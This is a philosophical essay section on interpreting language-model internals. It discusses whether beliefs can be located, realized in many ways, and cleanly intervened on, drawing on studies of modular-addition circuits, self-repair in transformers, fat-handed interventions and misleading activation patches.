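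### A running record of a system's attitudes

Chalmers's proposal for propositional interpretability may seem to need separate, locatable beliefs. Its central challenge is to build a "thought logger", which would take a specification of an AI system and list the system's attitudes as they change. For a chess-playing system, an entry might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

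The idea comes from a problem David Lewis set in 1974, which was to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means, given all the physical facts about him. Donald Davidson had posed a similar problem but allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour. Chalmers lets the interpreter use everything researchers can know about a network, including its weights, activations, outputs and training history, as well as relevant facts about its surroundings.

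Thought logging doesn't require each attitude to have its own place in the network. A thought logger could work out one belief from the state of the entire network, just as an engineer can calculate a car's top speed from its full specification. Chalmers says the project doesn't need a language of thought, and treats "mechanism logging", which would record the internal mechanisms responsible for each attitude, as optional. Chalmers also says that lasting attitudes are encoded in a network's weights and active ones in its activations, but each attitude could still be spread across all the weights or all the activations.

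The content of some beliefs and goals may depend partly on things outside the network. Chalmers discusses a popular view that a thought is about water only if the thinker has the right connection to actual water. On this view, two identical networks in different surroundings could have different beliefs. Chalmers suggests either giving the logger information about the surroundings or limiting it to content that depends only on what is inside the network.

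Current methods cover a narrower range of propositions than the project requires. Feng and colleagues (2024), for example, trained probes to find names and countries in a model's activations, and used a "binding subspace" to work out which name went with which country. They could then identify propositions such as that Greg lives in Italy. This is an advance on finding features for Greg and Italy separately, but it works only for a few kinds of statement chosen in advance. Causal tracing has a similar limit, since researchers must choose a fact before they can trace it. If a system that believes p also believes "p or q" for every q, it has infinitely many beliefs and no log could list them all, so Chalmers suggests recording only active attitudes or the most significant ones.

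Dennett's chess program would be a good test of a thought logger. A logger that listed only contents with their own vehicles would omit the program's belief that it should get its queen out early, which is what its opponent most needs to know. To include that belief, the logger would have to infer what the program tends to do across many positions, and its entry for mechanisms might have to name most of the program.

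## Whether one belief can be realized in many different ways

Schwitzgebel describes two friends, one who "believes" things and one who "schmelieves" them. They behave alike despite their different inner workings. If they share a belief, then one belief can have more than one physical basis. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, and many have taken it to show that a mental state is not the same as any type of brain state. If beliefs in neural networks are like this too, a researcher who finds one in layer 17 has found only one of the places it could be.

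### The argument from many bases

In 1967 Hilary Putnam used multiple realizability against the identity theory, on which each type of mental state is a type of brain state, much as lightning is a type of electrical discharge. The argument is short:

1. If pain is a certain type of brain state, nothing without that brain state can be in pain.
2. Creatures with very different brains, and perhaps machines, could be in pain.
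3. So pain is not that type of brain state, and the same goes for any other type someone might propose.

The same reasoning applies to beliefs. Putnam concluded that a mental state is defined by its role, so different physical systems can have the same mental state, just as different hardware can run the same program. Jerry Fodor (1974) argued that if a psychological state corresponds to a long list of unrelated physical states, psychology has its own subject matter and doesn't reduce to neuroscience.

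William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999) objected that the argument that one mental state can have many physical bases describes the mind coarsely and the brain finely. Its proponents count a hungry person and a hungry octopus as being in the same mental state, ignoring any differences in their hunger, but treat every chemical difference between their brains as important. Neuroscientists, by contrast, identify brain areas partly by what the areas do, and they find the same areas in different people and species. If the mind and brain were described in equal detail, each mental state might turn out to have just one physical basis.

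McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, reply that this strategy fails for artificial networks, which have no anatomy in common with brains. A network and a person could be said to share a brain area only if the area were defined entirely by its function. The area itself would then be multiply realizable, in cells or in silicon, and Putnam would be right. Their reply seems correct, provided that some network really does share a psychological state with people, which they think plausible but don't claim to have shown. Bechtel and Mundale's point about detail is still a useful warning, because whether two networks do "the same thing" in "different ways" depends on how finely one describes each.

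Bechtel and Mundale also argued that if mental states were multiply realizable, neuroscience would be irrelevant to psychology, which it isn't. McGrath and Russin reply that people can play chess with wooden pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer, yet someone who didn't know the rules could learn from a wooden set that the eight identical pieces in the front row probably move alike. So studying one realization can teach us about the role even when other realizations look nothing like it.

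The chess example also shows that the classical argument gives little reason to doubt localization. No shape or material makes something a pawn, but every pawn in a given game is on a particular square. Similarly, a belief could have a definite location in one network even if no location is essential to having it.

When people apply the idea to neural networks, they often run together three situations:

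- Different networks do the same task in different ways.
- One network uses different parts on different inputs, or after more training.
- One network has back-up parts, so it still gives the right answer after a researcher removes the parts it normally uses.

### Different networks, one task

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. A clock face does this with 12, so eight hours after six o'clock is two o'clock. The networks used 59 instead of 12. They learned to represent each number as a point on a circle, and the paper describes two ways the networks then computed the sum.

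The Clock method adds angles. On a 12-hour face, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180 degrees. These add up to 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, where 2 is.

The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which is inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. For example, the midpoint of 8 and 6 is on the line that runs from 30 to 210 degrees, and every pair with a midpoint on that line, other than at the centre, adds up to 2. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle because their midpoint is always the centre, whatever their sum. This happens with 1 and 7, which add up to 8, and with 2 and 8, which add up to 10.

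The two methods therefore give different scores to a possible answer c. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

For 8 and 6, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 and the Pizza gives it 0.87. For opposite numbers, the Pizza gives it a score of 0.

Zhong and colleagues concluded that a standard transformer used the Clock, while one with attention fixed to be uniform used the Pizza. When they isolated single circles in the second network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The Pizza method handles numbers on opposite sides of a circle poorly. The network compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that opposites on one circle were not opposites on another. It got 32.8% of sums right with one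 circle and 91.4% with three.

Two later papers disputed that these were different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) accept that the circuits may differ but argue that they all carry out the same, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and combining several groups gives the right one the highest score. The theory predicts that the number of groups needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus (59 in the original experiments), and this held in Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler ones.

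In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further and deny that the Clock occurs in practice. They downloaded trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the inputs to the neurons after the attention block. These inputs should have formed a ring if the supposed Clock network had already added the angles. They formed a filled disc instead, as in the Pizza network, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of their variation. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave the same result. A network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding their vectors first, formed a torus in four dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that flattening this torus produces the disc, and they count both as versions of one representation.

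So a standard example of different networks using different algorithms is now in doubt. But the original two networks did differ measurably. The score for the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the two numbers in the Pizza network and much less in the other. The dispute is partly about how big a difference must be to count as a different algorithm, which is Bechtel and Mundale's question about detail again.

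Findings on one language task are less disputed. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Researchers have found that two sizes of GPT-2 use the same circuit to do this, while Pythia models use a different one.

If causal tracing shows where GPT-2 XL carries a fact, that result holds even if Pythia carries the fact elsewhere. Such differences between networks rule out only general claims, such as the claim that any model that has learned the fact must carry it in its middle layers.

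### One network, different parts

A single network can also change which parts it uses. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that the algorithm for a task can stay much the same during training while the components that carry it out change. Putnam made a similar point about brains, where one region can sometimes take over another's work. The input matters too. In one case, placing a short question before a simple fact changed its truth direction.

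If a belief can be realized in many ways, researchers who claim to have located it must specify which prompts and which version of the model the claim covers. "Layer 17 carries the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle" might be true for plain statements but false for questions, or true today but false after another month of training. They must also specify whether "located" refers to activations or weights, because a new prompt can change which activations carry a fact but not which weights store it, while more training can change both.

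These cases also raise the question of whether there is only one belief. Suppose a model completes "The Space Needle is in" using one set of weights and answers "Which city has the Space Needle?" using another. By Davies's test, the model would not have a single piece of tacit knowledge, because no single internal state produces both answers. A dispositionalist could still call it one belief if the model's answers, inferences and advice fit together. If they didn't, as with ROME's one-way edits, it would be more accurate to say the model had two associations that happened to agree.

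### Back-up parts in a single run

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied what happens when a network loses a part in the middle of a task. (This is Thomas McGrath, whereas Russin's co-author is Sam Whitman McGrath.) They used a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They removed one layer's attention or MLP output at a time by replacing it with output from other prompts, and measured the importance of each in two ways:

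- The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer, with all other layers held as they were.
- The total effect is how far that score falls when the researchers remove the layer and let later layers respond.

For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that rely on it. In the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that had been adding 10 points would lower the answer's score by only about 3.

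Part of the recovery came from attention. When the researchers removed attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more. The rest came from late MLP blocks that normally lower the top answer's score and now lowered it less. Earlier researchers had found back-up heads in GPT-2 small and suggested dropout as the reason, because it switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so networks can develop the ability to compensate for removed parts without it.

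This is overdetermination, or something close to it, rather than strict multiple realization. (Some philosophers reserve "overdetermination" for causes that are all active, and use "pre-emption" when one cause acts and another is a backup.) Multiple realization requires the same state to have different bases on different occasions. The intact run is a single occasion with one set of parts, some of which may be spare. After the removal, the model still gives the right answer, but it may no longer be in the same state.

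Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, show that removing single parts can be misleading. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads are mainly responsible for supplying "Mary" in the sentence about the drink. The model's preference for the right name over the wrong one is normally 2.57, and removing all three heads lowers it by only 0.28, because eight known back-up heads compensate. Removing the main heads and the back-ups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

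Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of each part in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant back-up from a useless part, since removing either makes no difference. They therefore measure the effect of removing each head twice, with the main heads present and with them gone, and look for heads whose effect grows. This method ranked a known back-up above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the method's score fell to about 40%, worse than guessing, so the back-ups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

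Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of these apparent back-ups never switch on. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried over half of the signal for the verdict. They then varied that signal gradually instead of simply deleting it. Let λ be 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neurons no longer favour either verdict, and −1 when they carry the signal for the opposite verdict. The contribution of a later part was close to

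E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" and γ are fixed numbers for that part. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. In the intact model the part contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so it works against the verdict. With the signal removed it contributes 1, and with the signal reversed it contributes 4. A researcher who compared only the first two values might think that a back-up had come to the rescue. But the part responds in the same way throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call such a part a counterweight, because it pulls against the signal in the intact model too. A real switch would stay flat until the signal became weak enough, and then jump.

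Of the 81 later directions that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably in this way, 52 as counterweights and 16 by reinforcing the signal. In GPT-2 small's circuit for names, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test followed the rule, all as counterweights. This is strong evidence that much self-repair is a side effect of how the intact network works, but it doesn't rule out true back-ups. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes both kinds of self-repair in one model, Pythia-410M. As its researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information, back-up heads responded more strongly and other heads gradually stopped suppressing the answer.

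Parts of a network oppose each other in a similar way during ordinary runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. The correction gets stronger or weaker with the previous layer's contribution, so weakening a layer would automatically weaken the opposition to it. The next layer may also partly erase a feature found in one layer's output, which affects claims about where a network carries something.

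Back-up parts mainly affect what researchers can conclude from a failed intervention. If removing layer 17 leaves the answer "Seattle" unchanged, layer 17 may still have produced that answer in the intact run, with a back-up taking over only after the removal. Altering the part that carries a belief may therefore not change the belief, and an experimenter may have to alter the back-ups as well. Back-ups matter less when an intervention succeeds, though the size of the effect will understate what the part normally does.

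### Whether redundancy defeats causal explanation

Some critics of mechanistic interpretability argue that the Hydra effect limits causal explanation of neural networks in general. If a network can produce the same behaviour by many routes, they say, intervening on its parts can't establish what causes the behaviour. They add that a network's activations can differ a great deal while its behaviour stays the same.

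The Hydra effect is a strange basis for this conclusion, because McGrath and colleagues discovered it by intervening on parts of the network. They could identify which later layers responded and by how much, and most other attention layers barely changed. Redundancy made one kind of experiment misleading, and a better causal experiment revealed the problem.

*Representation in large language models* gives a general version of this reply. Suppose a house burns down after a grease fire and a lightning strike. An investigator with a time machine could go back and prevent only the grease fire, then go back again and prevent only the lightning strike. If the house burns both times, either event was enough to burn it down. The fire was overdetermined, and that explains why the house burned. Researchers can do the equivalent with a network, because they can run it on the same input as often as they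 like (*Representation in large language models*).

The investigator already knows that there were two fires, but a researcher who removes one attention head, then another, and sees no change either time can't tell whether each backs up the other or neither matters. Removing both at once would settle it. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind on mice that had to remember a planned movement. When neuroscientists briefly silenced the relevant area on one side of the brain, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the mouse had to move. The two sides were partly redundant, and each could restore the other.

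The critics are right that redundancy makes causal explanation laborious in practice. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but these form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and current models are far larger. Gong and colleagues avoid searching through these combinations only because a researcher tells their method which main heads to remove first. With so many combinations to test, researchers will sometimes miss a back-up. This limits what they can find out with a given number of experiments, but it gives no reason to think that the network's behaviour lacks causes in its parts.

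### What would have to stay the same

A list of parts is a poor explanation if it keeps growing with every new model and prompt. The last of Hu and colleagues' five principles for interpreting experiments is to look for what remains constant across implementations. Researchers who follow it may need to reconsider their choice of neurons, features or circuits, which the first principle says to treat as a hypothesis. For example, separate training runs of a sparse autoencoder may find different features that occupy the same subspace. The subspace is then a better candidate for a location than any of the features.

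In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) offer a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without first working out what it is. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task. Then they check whether a network's activations are more similar to its own variant's or to the other network's, allowing for linear transformations. The two networks score 0 if the variant is always closer, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, which means this measure can't distinguish them.

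Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built six networks by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 variants of each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high against each other. Networks with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while sorting networks scored 0.01 against counting networks. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, the average score between models of the same family (GPT-2 or Pythia) was 0.73 for one family and 0.92 for the other, while models from different families scored 0.13. This agrees with the earlier finding that the two families use different circuits, although a few pairs from different families scored higher than expected.

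Two ways of sorting are the same algorithm if the description is just "sort the list and check it", and different algorithms if the description also includes the order of the steps. Sun and Toneva accept that their verdicts depend on the level of abstraction they choose, and report that trying to avoid choosing one leads to absurd results.

A description can stay the same across different networks because it is vague. For example, "adds correctly" fits every network that adds correctly, however it works inside. A useful description must predict something more, such as which sums a damaged network will get wrong. It should be proportional, with enough detail to make such predictions and no more, though more than one description might meet this standard.

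To test whether one belief can be realized in many ways, researchers would check whether the same higher-level causal model holds while the parts that implement it vary. That model might have a variable for the Space Needle's city, which affects a network's answers about what state the tower is in, how to get there and what else is nearby. Researchers would look for the parts that play this role in several networks, on several kinds of prompt, and with the usual parts removed, and set the variable to Paris in each case. If these answers always changed together, there would be good reason to say that one belief has several bases. If some interventions changed only the name of the city, those parts would be different ways of producing the word "Seattle" rather than bases of the belief.

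## Whether an intervention can change one belief and nothing else

Setting a variable for the Space Needle's city to Paris is a good test only if nothing else the researcher changed could have produced the new answers. A fat-handed intervention, like a hand too big to press one piano key at a time, fails this requirement because it also changes something that affects the outcome by a separate route.

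### Two kinds of fat-handedness

Suppose a teacher lights a coal fire to test whether a warm classroom makes pupils sleepy. The pupils doze off, but the fire also gave off fumes, which can make people sleepy too, so the teacher can't tell whether the warmth had any effect. The teacher could repeat the experiment with an electric heater.

Suppose someone changes the picture on a screen to find out whether the new one makes people laugh. Changing the picture requires changing pixels, and the pixels affect the viewers, but they are not a rival explanation of the laughter.

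*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) distinguishes these two kinds of fat-handedness. Heat and fumes are independent, and either could have caused the sleepiness alone. A picture, however, can't change unless its pixels do. A patch to a neural network can be fat-handed in both ways. If it changes a belief, it has to change some of the activations that make up the belief, which is harmless. But it may also change activations that are unrelated to the belief and still push the model towards a different answer.

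### An argument that beliefs cause nothing

Woodward's definitions of 2003 do not separate the two kinds. Baumgartner (2010), in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, shows that they therefore seem to rule out higher-level causes altogether. Let B be a model's belief about where the Space Needle is, A the activations on which B supervenes, and Y the model's answer. The argument then runs as follows:

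1. B causes Y only if some possible intervention changes B and is independent of every cause of Y that is not on a path through B.
2. B supervenes on A without being identical to A, so B cannot change unless A does.
3. A causes Y.
4. Supervenience is not causation, so A has a path to Y that does not go through B.
5. An intervention on B would therefore have to be independent of A, which step 2 makes impossible.
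6. So B does not cause Y.

The same reasoning would show that the picture on the screen never made anyone laugh. Baumgartner accepts that the argument is valid but thinks its conclusion is false, because scientists, not philosophers, should find out which higher-level causes exist. So one of its premises must be wrong.

One option is to deny that B and A are distinct. Jaegwon Kim proposed defining a mental state by its role and identifying each instance of it with whatever plays that role in that case. If B is identical to A in this network, changing A is changing B. This is compatible with multiple realizability, because the same belief could be identical to something else in another network.

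Shapiro and Sober (2007) and Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, argue that such arguments hold the wrong things fixed. Shapiro and Sober say that to find out whether a belief affects an answer, we should hold fixed the common causes of both, but not the states on which the belief supervenes. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, spell out the amendment this requires. An intervention on X may now affect Y through X or through anything related to X by supervenience, and we don't have to hold those related things fixed. Patching A can then count as intervening on B.

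This gives the right result for the picture and the pixels, but it causes a problem for localization claims. A belief also supervenes on the whole network, so exempting everything it supervenes on would permit any change to the network. The exemption has to be limited to the parts that make up the belief, so a researcher must already know which parts those are to judge whether a patch was a clean intervention on the belief. If a patch changes 1,000 activations and only 200 of them belong to the belief, the other 800 may have produced the new answer.

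A more radical response is that supervenience has no place in a causal model. It should be possible to set the variables in such a model separately, and B and A can't be. It would be just as odd to ask whether a different total on a restaurant bill would annoy a customer if every item stayed the same. Causal abstraction already avoids the problem because the variable for the city is in the simple model, the activations are in the detailed one, and the translation between them is not a causal arrow in either. This seems a cleaner solution than an exemption, but researchers still have to discover which activations correspond to the variable.

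### Parts and wholes

In 2007 Carl Craver proposed that experiments could identify the parts of a mechanism as well as its causes. On his mutual manipulability account, a part of a system helps make up the system's behaviour if changing either one changes the other. Baumgartner and Gebharter illustrate this with the Mimosa, a plant whose leaves move when touched. Blocking the flow of potassium in certain cells interferes with the movement, and touching the plant to make it move also changes the potassium in those cells. On Craver's account, the release of potassium therefore helps make up the movement.

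The touch does not change the cells by moving the leaves. No cause can move the leaves without changing the cells, so every intervention on the movement is fat-handed. Baumgartner and Gebharter prove that, under Woodward's original definitions, mutual manipulability implies that nothing ever makes up anything. Under the amended definitions, the movement and the cells count as causes of each other. To avoid this, they add that it must be possible to change a cause before its effect changes. A whole and its parts change at the same time, so neither then counts as a cause of the other.

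They also used fat-handedness as evidence of how the leaves and the cells are related. If the touch affects the two separately, which would explain why they change together, then someone who tries enough ways of moving the leaves should eventually find one that doesn't affect the cells. If every attempt fails, the best explanation is that the activity of the cells makes up the movement. Romero, in *Why there isn’t inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015), had also used fat-handed interventions to explain how wholes and parts are related without supposing that either causes the other.

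This idea could help to separate the parts of a belief from things the belief merely depends on. For example, if researchers can change the belief by patching a middle layer, without changing the initial vector for "Needle", then that vector isn't part of the belief. To use this method, researchers need some way to tell that the belief has changed and not just the answer. The conclusions are also provisional, because researchers might later find a way to change the belief without affecting a part that all earlier interventions had affected.

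Craver and colleagues' revision of 2021 does without interventions on wholes. It treats a behaviour as a process that leads from an input to an output, and says that a part contributes to making up the behaviour if it is causally between them. One of their examples is a roundworm that backs away when someone taps its head. Three experiments test whether a certain neuron is part of the mechanism:

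- Tap the head while silencing the neuron, and see whether this changes or prevents the retreat.
- Stimulate the neuron without a tap, and see whether the worm retreats.
- Tap the head, and see whether the neuron fires as the worm retreats.

The neuron's activity must also match across the experiments, in kind and roughly in amount. For example, too much stimulation can kill the neuron, but brushing the worm's head with a hair never does. An experiment that killed the neuron this way would reveal little about how the worm responds to touch.

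In a language model, the same three experiments would be ablating some activations, patching them, and recording them in an ordinary run. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) objects that being causally between an input and an output is just ordinary causation. The revised account therefore no longer explains how constituting something differs from causing it. The paper also points out that a part can fail the tests and still belong to the mechanism, so failing them doesn't show that something is not a part.

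Their most practical objection is that a part could pass all the tests without transmitting any information. Suppose a group of activations responds to the names of landmarks only on English prompts, and affects the answer only on French prompts. Recording the activations on English prompts would show a response, and patching them on French prompts would show an effect. A researcher who pooled the results would conclude that the activations carry the landmark's name to the answer, but they don't do so in either language.

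Baumgartner and Casini prefer an account in which a set of parts makes up a behaviour if it meets four conditions. The parts must lie within the behaviour in space and time. Every cause of the behaviour must also change at least one of the parts. Every part must be needed for this to hold, and the pattern must hold no matter how many more causes one considers.

The condition about space and time is easy to check for a plant, because we can see that the cells are in the leaves, but it is much harder to check for a belief, because the belief's location is what is in dispute. So a causal test alone does not show that a given part makes up a belief. Craver and colleagues' experiments give evidence that certain activations carry information from the prompt to the answer. To conclude that those activations make up the belief, we also need an independent reason to count them as part of it.

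### A patch that opens an unused route

The harmful kind of fat-handedness also occurs in networks. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) found that patching a direction can have exactly the intended effect through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

Their simplest example is a network that turns a number x into three hidden activations, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and then computes

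output = 2h₂ + h₃

Since h₂ is always 0, h₃ alone carries x to the output, which always equals x. The first activation, h₁, also equals x but has no connection to the output.

Suppose a researcher runs the network with x = 1 and patches in activations from a run with x = −1. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0) changes the sum h₁ + h₂ from 1 to −1. The difference h₁ − h₂ stays at 1 and h₃ stays the same, so h₁ becomes 0 and h₂ becomes −1.

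| What the researcher patches | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ alone | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |
| h₃ alone | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |

The direction (1, 1, 0) combines h₁, which varies but has no effect on the output, with h₂, which could affect the output but never varies. Makelov and colleagues call the first causally disconnected and the second dormant. The patch uses the difference in h₁ between the two runs to push h₂ to a value it never normally has, while h₃, which normally carries x, is still 1. Judging only by the outputs, the direction therefore seems to carry x as well as h₃ does.

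Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like "John gave Mary a drink". They used distributed alignment search to find directions that would make the model act as if the two names had swapped places. Patching along one such direction, in the MLP block of layer 8, reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching all of the block's hidden activations made the preference 8% stronger, which is hard to explain if the block normally carries the names' positions.

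A direction in the residual stream did much better. It reduced the preference by 140.7%, so on average the wrong name scored higher than the right one. Without the disconnected part, the reduction was still 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, where information has fewer ways to bypass a patch.

They also tested 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Patching a single direction in an MLP block could replace one fact with the other. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the whole block did almost nothing. Each single-direction patch is equivalent to a weight edit like those ROME makes, which may help explain why edits can succeed at layers that don't store the fact.

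Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common. When one part of a model sends information to another through the residual stream, every MLP block between them also receives it. A block that plays no role in the task will still have some activations that vary with the information and others that could produce the same effect as the information. A search for directions that change the answer can combine the two into one direction. In GPT-2 Small, the researchers found an effective direction even after replacing a block's weights with random numbers.

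In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these results as discoveries about the geometry of distributed representations. (Geiger is also an author of Makelov et al.) They point out that removing the disconnected part of a direction is an unreliable test. In the small network, even the direction for h₃ has a disconnected part, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Without that part, the patch keeps only 20% of its effect.

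This objection is correct. The same calculation gives 40% for the direction (1, 1, 0), so the misleading direction does better on the test than the genuine one. Rescaling what remains of each direction to length 1 before patching preserves the full effect of both. With or without rescaling, the test fails to pick out the genuine direction in this network.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 Small weak, because the patches in MLP blocks reversed the model's choice of name in at most 4.2% of cases. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to GPT-2 XL, where the patches did change the facts the model gave. A better reason for caution about the GPT-2 XL results is that the researchers fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts, and they say themselves that the effect is strongest when a search overfits a small set of examples.

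Which localization claim a researcher makes matters more than whether to call this an illusion. The patch shows that intervening along the direction (1, 1, 0) can change the small network's output. But the network does not carry x to its output along that direction, because h₂ is 0 for every input. The longer version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* accepts that such subspaces are in some sense a necessity of linear algebra, but still treats a patch as suspicious when it works only because of a part that cannot affect the output.

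### Checking for side effects

An intervention can also go wrong because the activations it changes carry more than one content. Jacqueline Harding proposed a control condition for this, which Yetman recommends in *Representation in large language models*. After an intervention on one property, probes for another property should give about the same predictions as before. For example, if a researcher changes which city a model represents the Space Needle as being in, the predictions of probes for its height and for the language of the prompt should stay about the same. If a probe's predictions change, the same activations may carry both contents.

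The control condition would not detect a dormant route. The small network has no property besides x, so there is nothing for the control to check, and the misleading patch passes. Even in a large model, researchers can test only the properties they think of. A probe may read information that the model doesn't use, so a change in the probe's output doesn't always mean that the intervention had a second route to the answer.

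Steering is especially likely to have side effects when a network uses superposition. In the earlier network that fits three properties into two neurons, adding the Seattle direction to the activations for a text in French halves the reading for French, and adding twice as much removes it. Two directions in a large model usually interfere less, but the interference grows with the strength of the steering. Experiments that push a feature far above its normal range, such as the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, are therefore poor evidence about what the feature does in ordinary use.

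If a model comes to believe that the Space Needle is in Paris, its answers about the tower's country and nearby sights should change too. These changes aren't side effects, and Woodward's conditions allow them because they come about through the belief. So researchers should want an intervention that affects the model's answers only through that belief, rather than one that changes the belief and nothing else.

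An intervention's side effects can be hard to distinguish from the consequences of the changed belief, because those consequences depend on what else the model believes. If an intervention makes a model place the Space Needle in Paris, the model's other beliefs could imply either that the tower has moved or that there are two of them, and its answers about Seattle's skyline would depend on which. A changed answer about the Space Needle's height would more likely be a side effect, and a changed answer about the boiling point of water would clearly be one.

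### Silencing a songbird's brain area

Neuroscientists have faced the same problem. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues temporarily silenced a small brain area called Nif in songbirds, which severely disrupted the birds' courtship songs. But when they destroyed Nif, the songs recovered without treatment. They found a similar contrast when they silenced or destroyed part of the motor cortex in rats that had learned a movement task.

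Briefly silencing Nif seemed to harm the song more than destroying it did. The explanation was in HVC, another area that helps control song. Suddenly silencing Nif disrupted HVC's activity, but HVC could do its own work without Nif once it had time to adjust. After a permanent lesion, both HVC's activity and the song returned to normal within days. Anyone who had only silenced Nif would have mistakenly attributed HVC's work to Nif.

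A temporary deficit does not always have this explanation. *Methods matter* describes studies of eye movements in which animals recovered after permanently losing either of two brain areas, but not after losing both. Each area could apparently compensate for the other, much as back-up parts do in a language model. Otchy and colleagues could tell which explanation was right for song because they also studied the area downstream.

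Hu and colleagues conclude that the result of an intervention depends on both the part that researchers changed and how everything else responds. They recommend stating in advance what operation a part is supposed to perform, so that researchers can predict which later quantities an intervention should change, when and how, and which it should leave almost unaffected. Ablating part of a language model is more like suddenly silencing part of a brain than lesioning it, because later layers receive unfamiliar activations within the same run and have no time to adjust.

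### Whether all sciences share the problem

Yetman defends interventions on language models by arguing that every science of complex systems has to deal with overlapping causes, and cites cases like brain stimulation. Neuroscientists disagree about how to interpret the results of stimulating the brain with magnetic pulses. If causal knowledge of brains is possible despite this, so is causal knowledge of neural networks.

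That is a good defence against the claim that fat-handedness rules out such knowledge in principle. The songbird case supports it, since further experiments revealed what had gone wrong with the first ones. But the defence doesn't show that any particular result is sound, so each science prone to this mistake still has to check for it.

Interpretability also faces a form of this problem that most lesion studies don't. A neuroscientist usually chooses a brain area and then observes what silencing it does. Distributed alignment search starts from the desired effect and looks for any direction that produces it, so it can find one that works through a dormant route. But researchers can record every activation in a network and rerun the same prompt with and without a patch, which makes it much easier for them than for neuroscientists to find out which route the effect took.

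To settle a case, researchers would need to keep the intervention within the network's normal range and measure its side effects. Craver and colleagues' matching condition is a good model for the first requirement, provided it is applied to the right activations. Even patching h₃ in the small network produces (1, 0, −1), a state that no input produces. This is harmless because the output depends only on h₂ and h₃, which are 0 and −1 whenever x is −1. Patching along (1, 1, 0) sets them to −1 and 1, a combination that no input produces. So the test should be whether the activations that later parts of the network use have a combination of values that occurs in ordinary runs.

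For the Space Needle, researchers could patch in activations from ordinary prompts about landmarks in Paris and check that later layers receive combinations of values they normally receive. Before looking at the results, they would list the answers that should change, such as the country and the nearest river, and those that should not, such as the tower's height and the location of the Golden Gate Bridge. If the results matched both lists on many kinds of prompt, the researchers could reasonably conclude that the patch had changed the model's belief about the Space Needle's city. If the patch worked only with abnormal values, or also changed the tower's height, the new answer of "Paris" would be weak evidence that they had found the belief.

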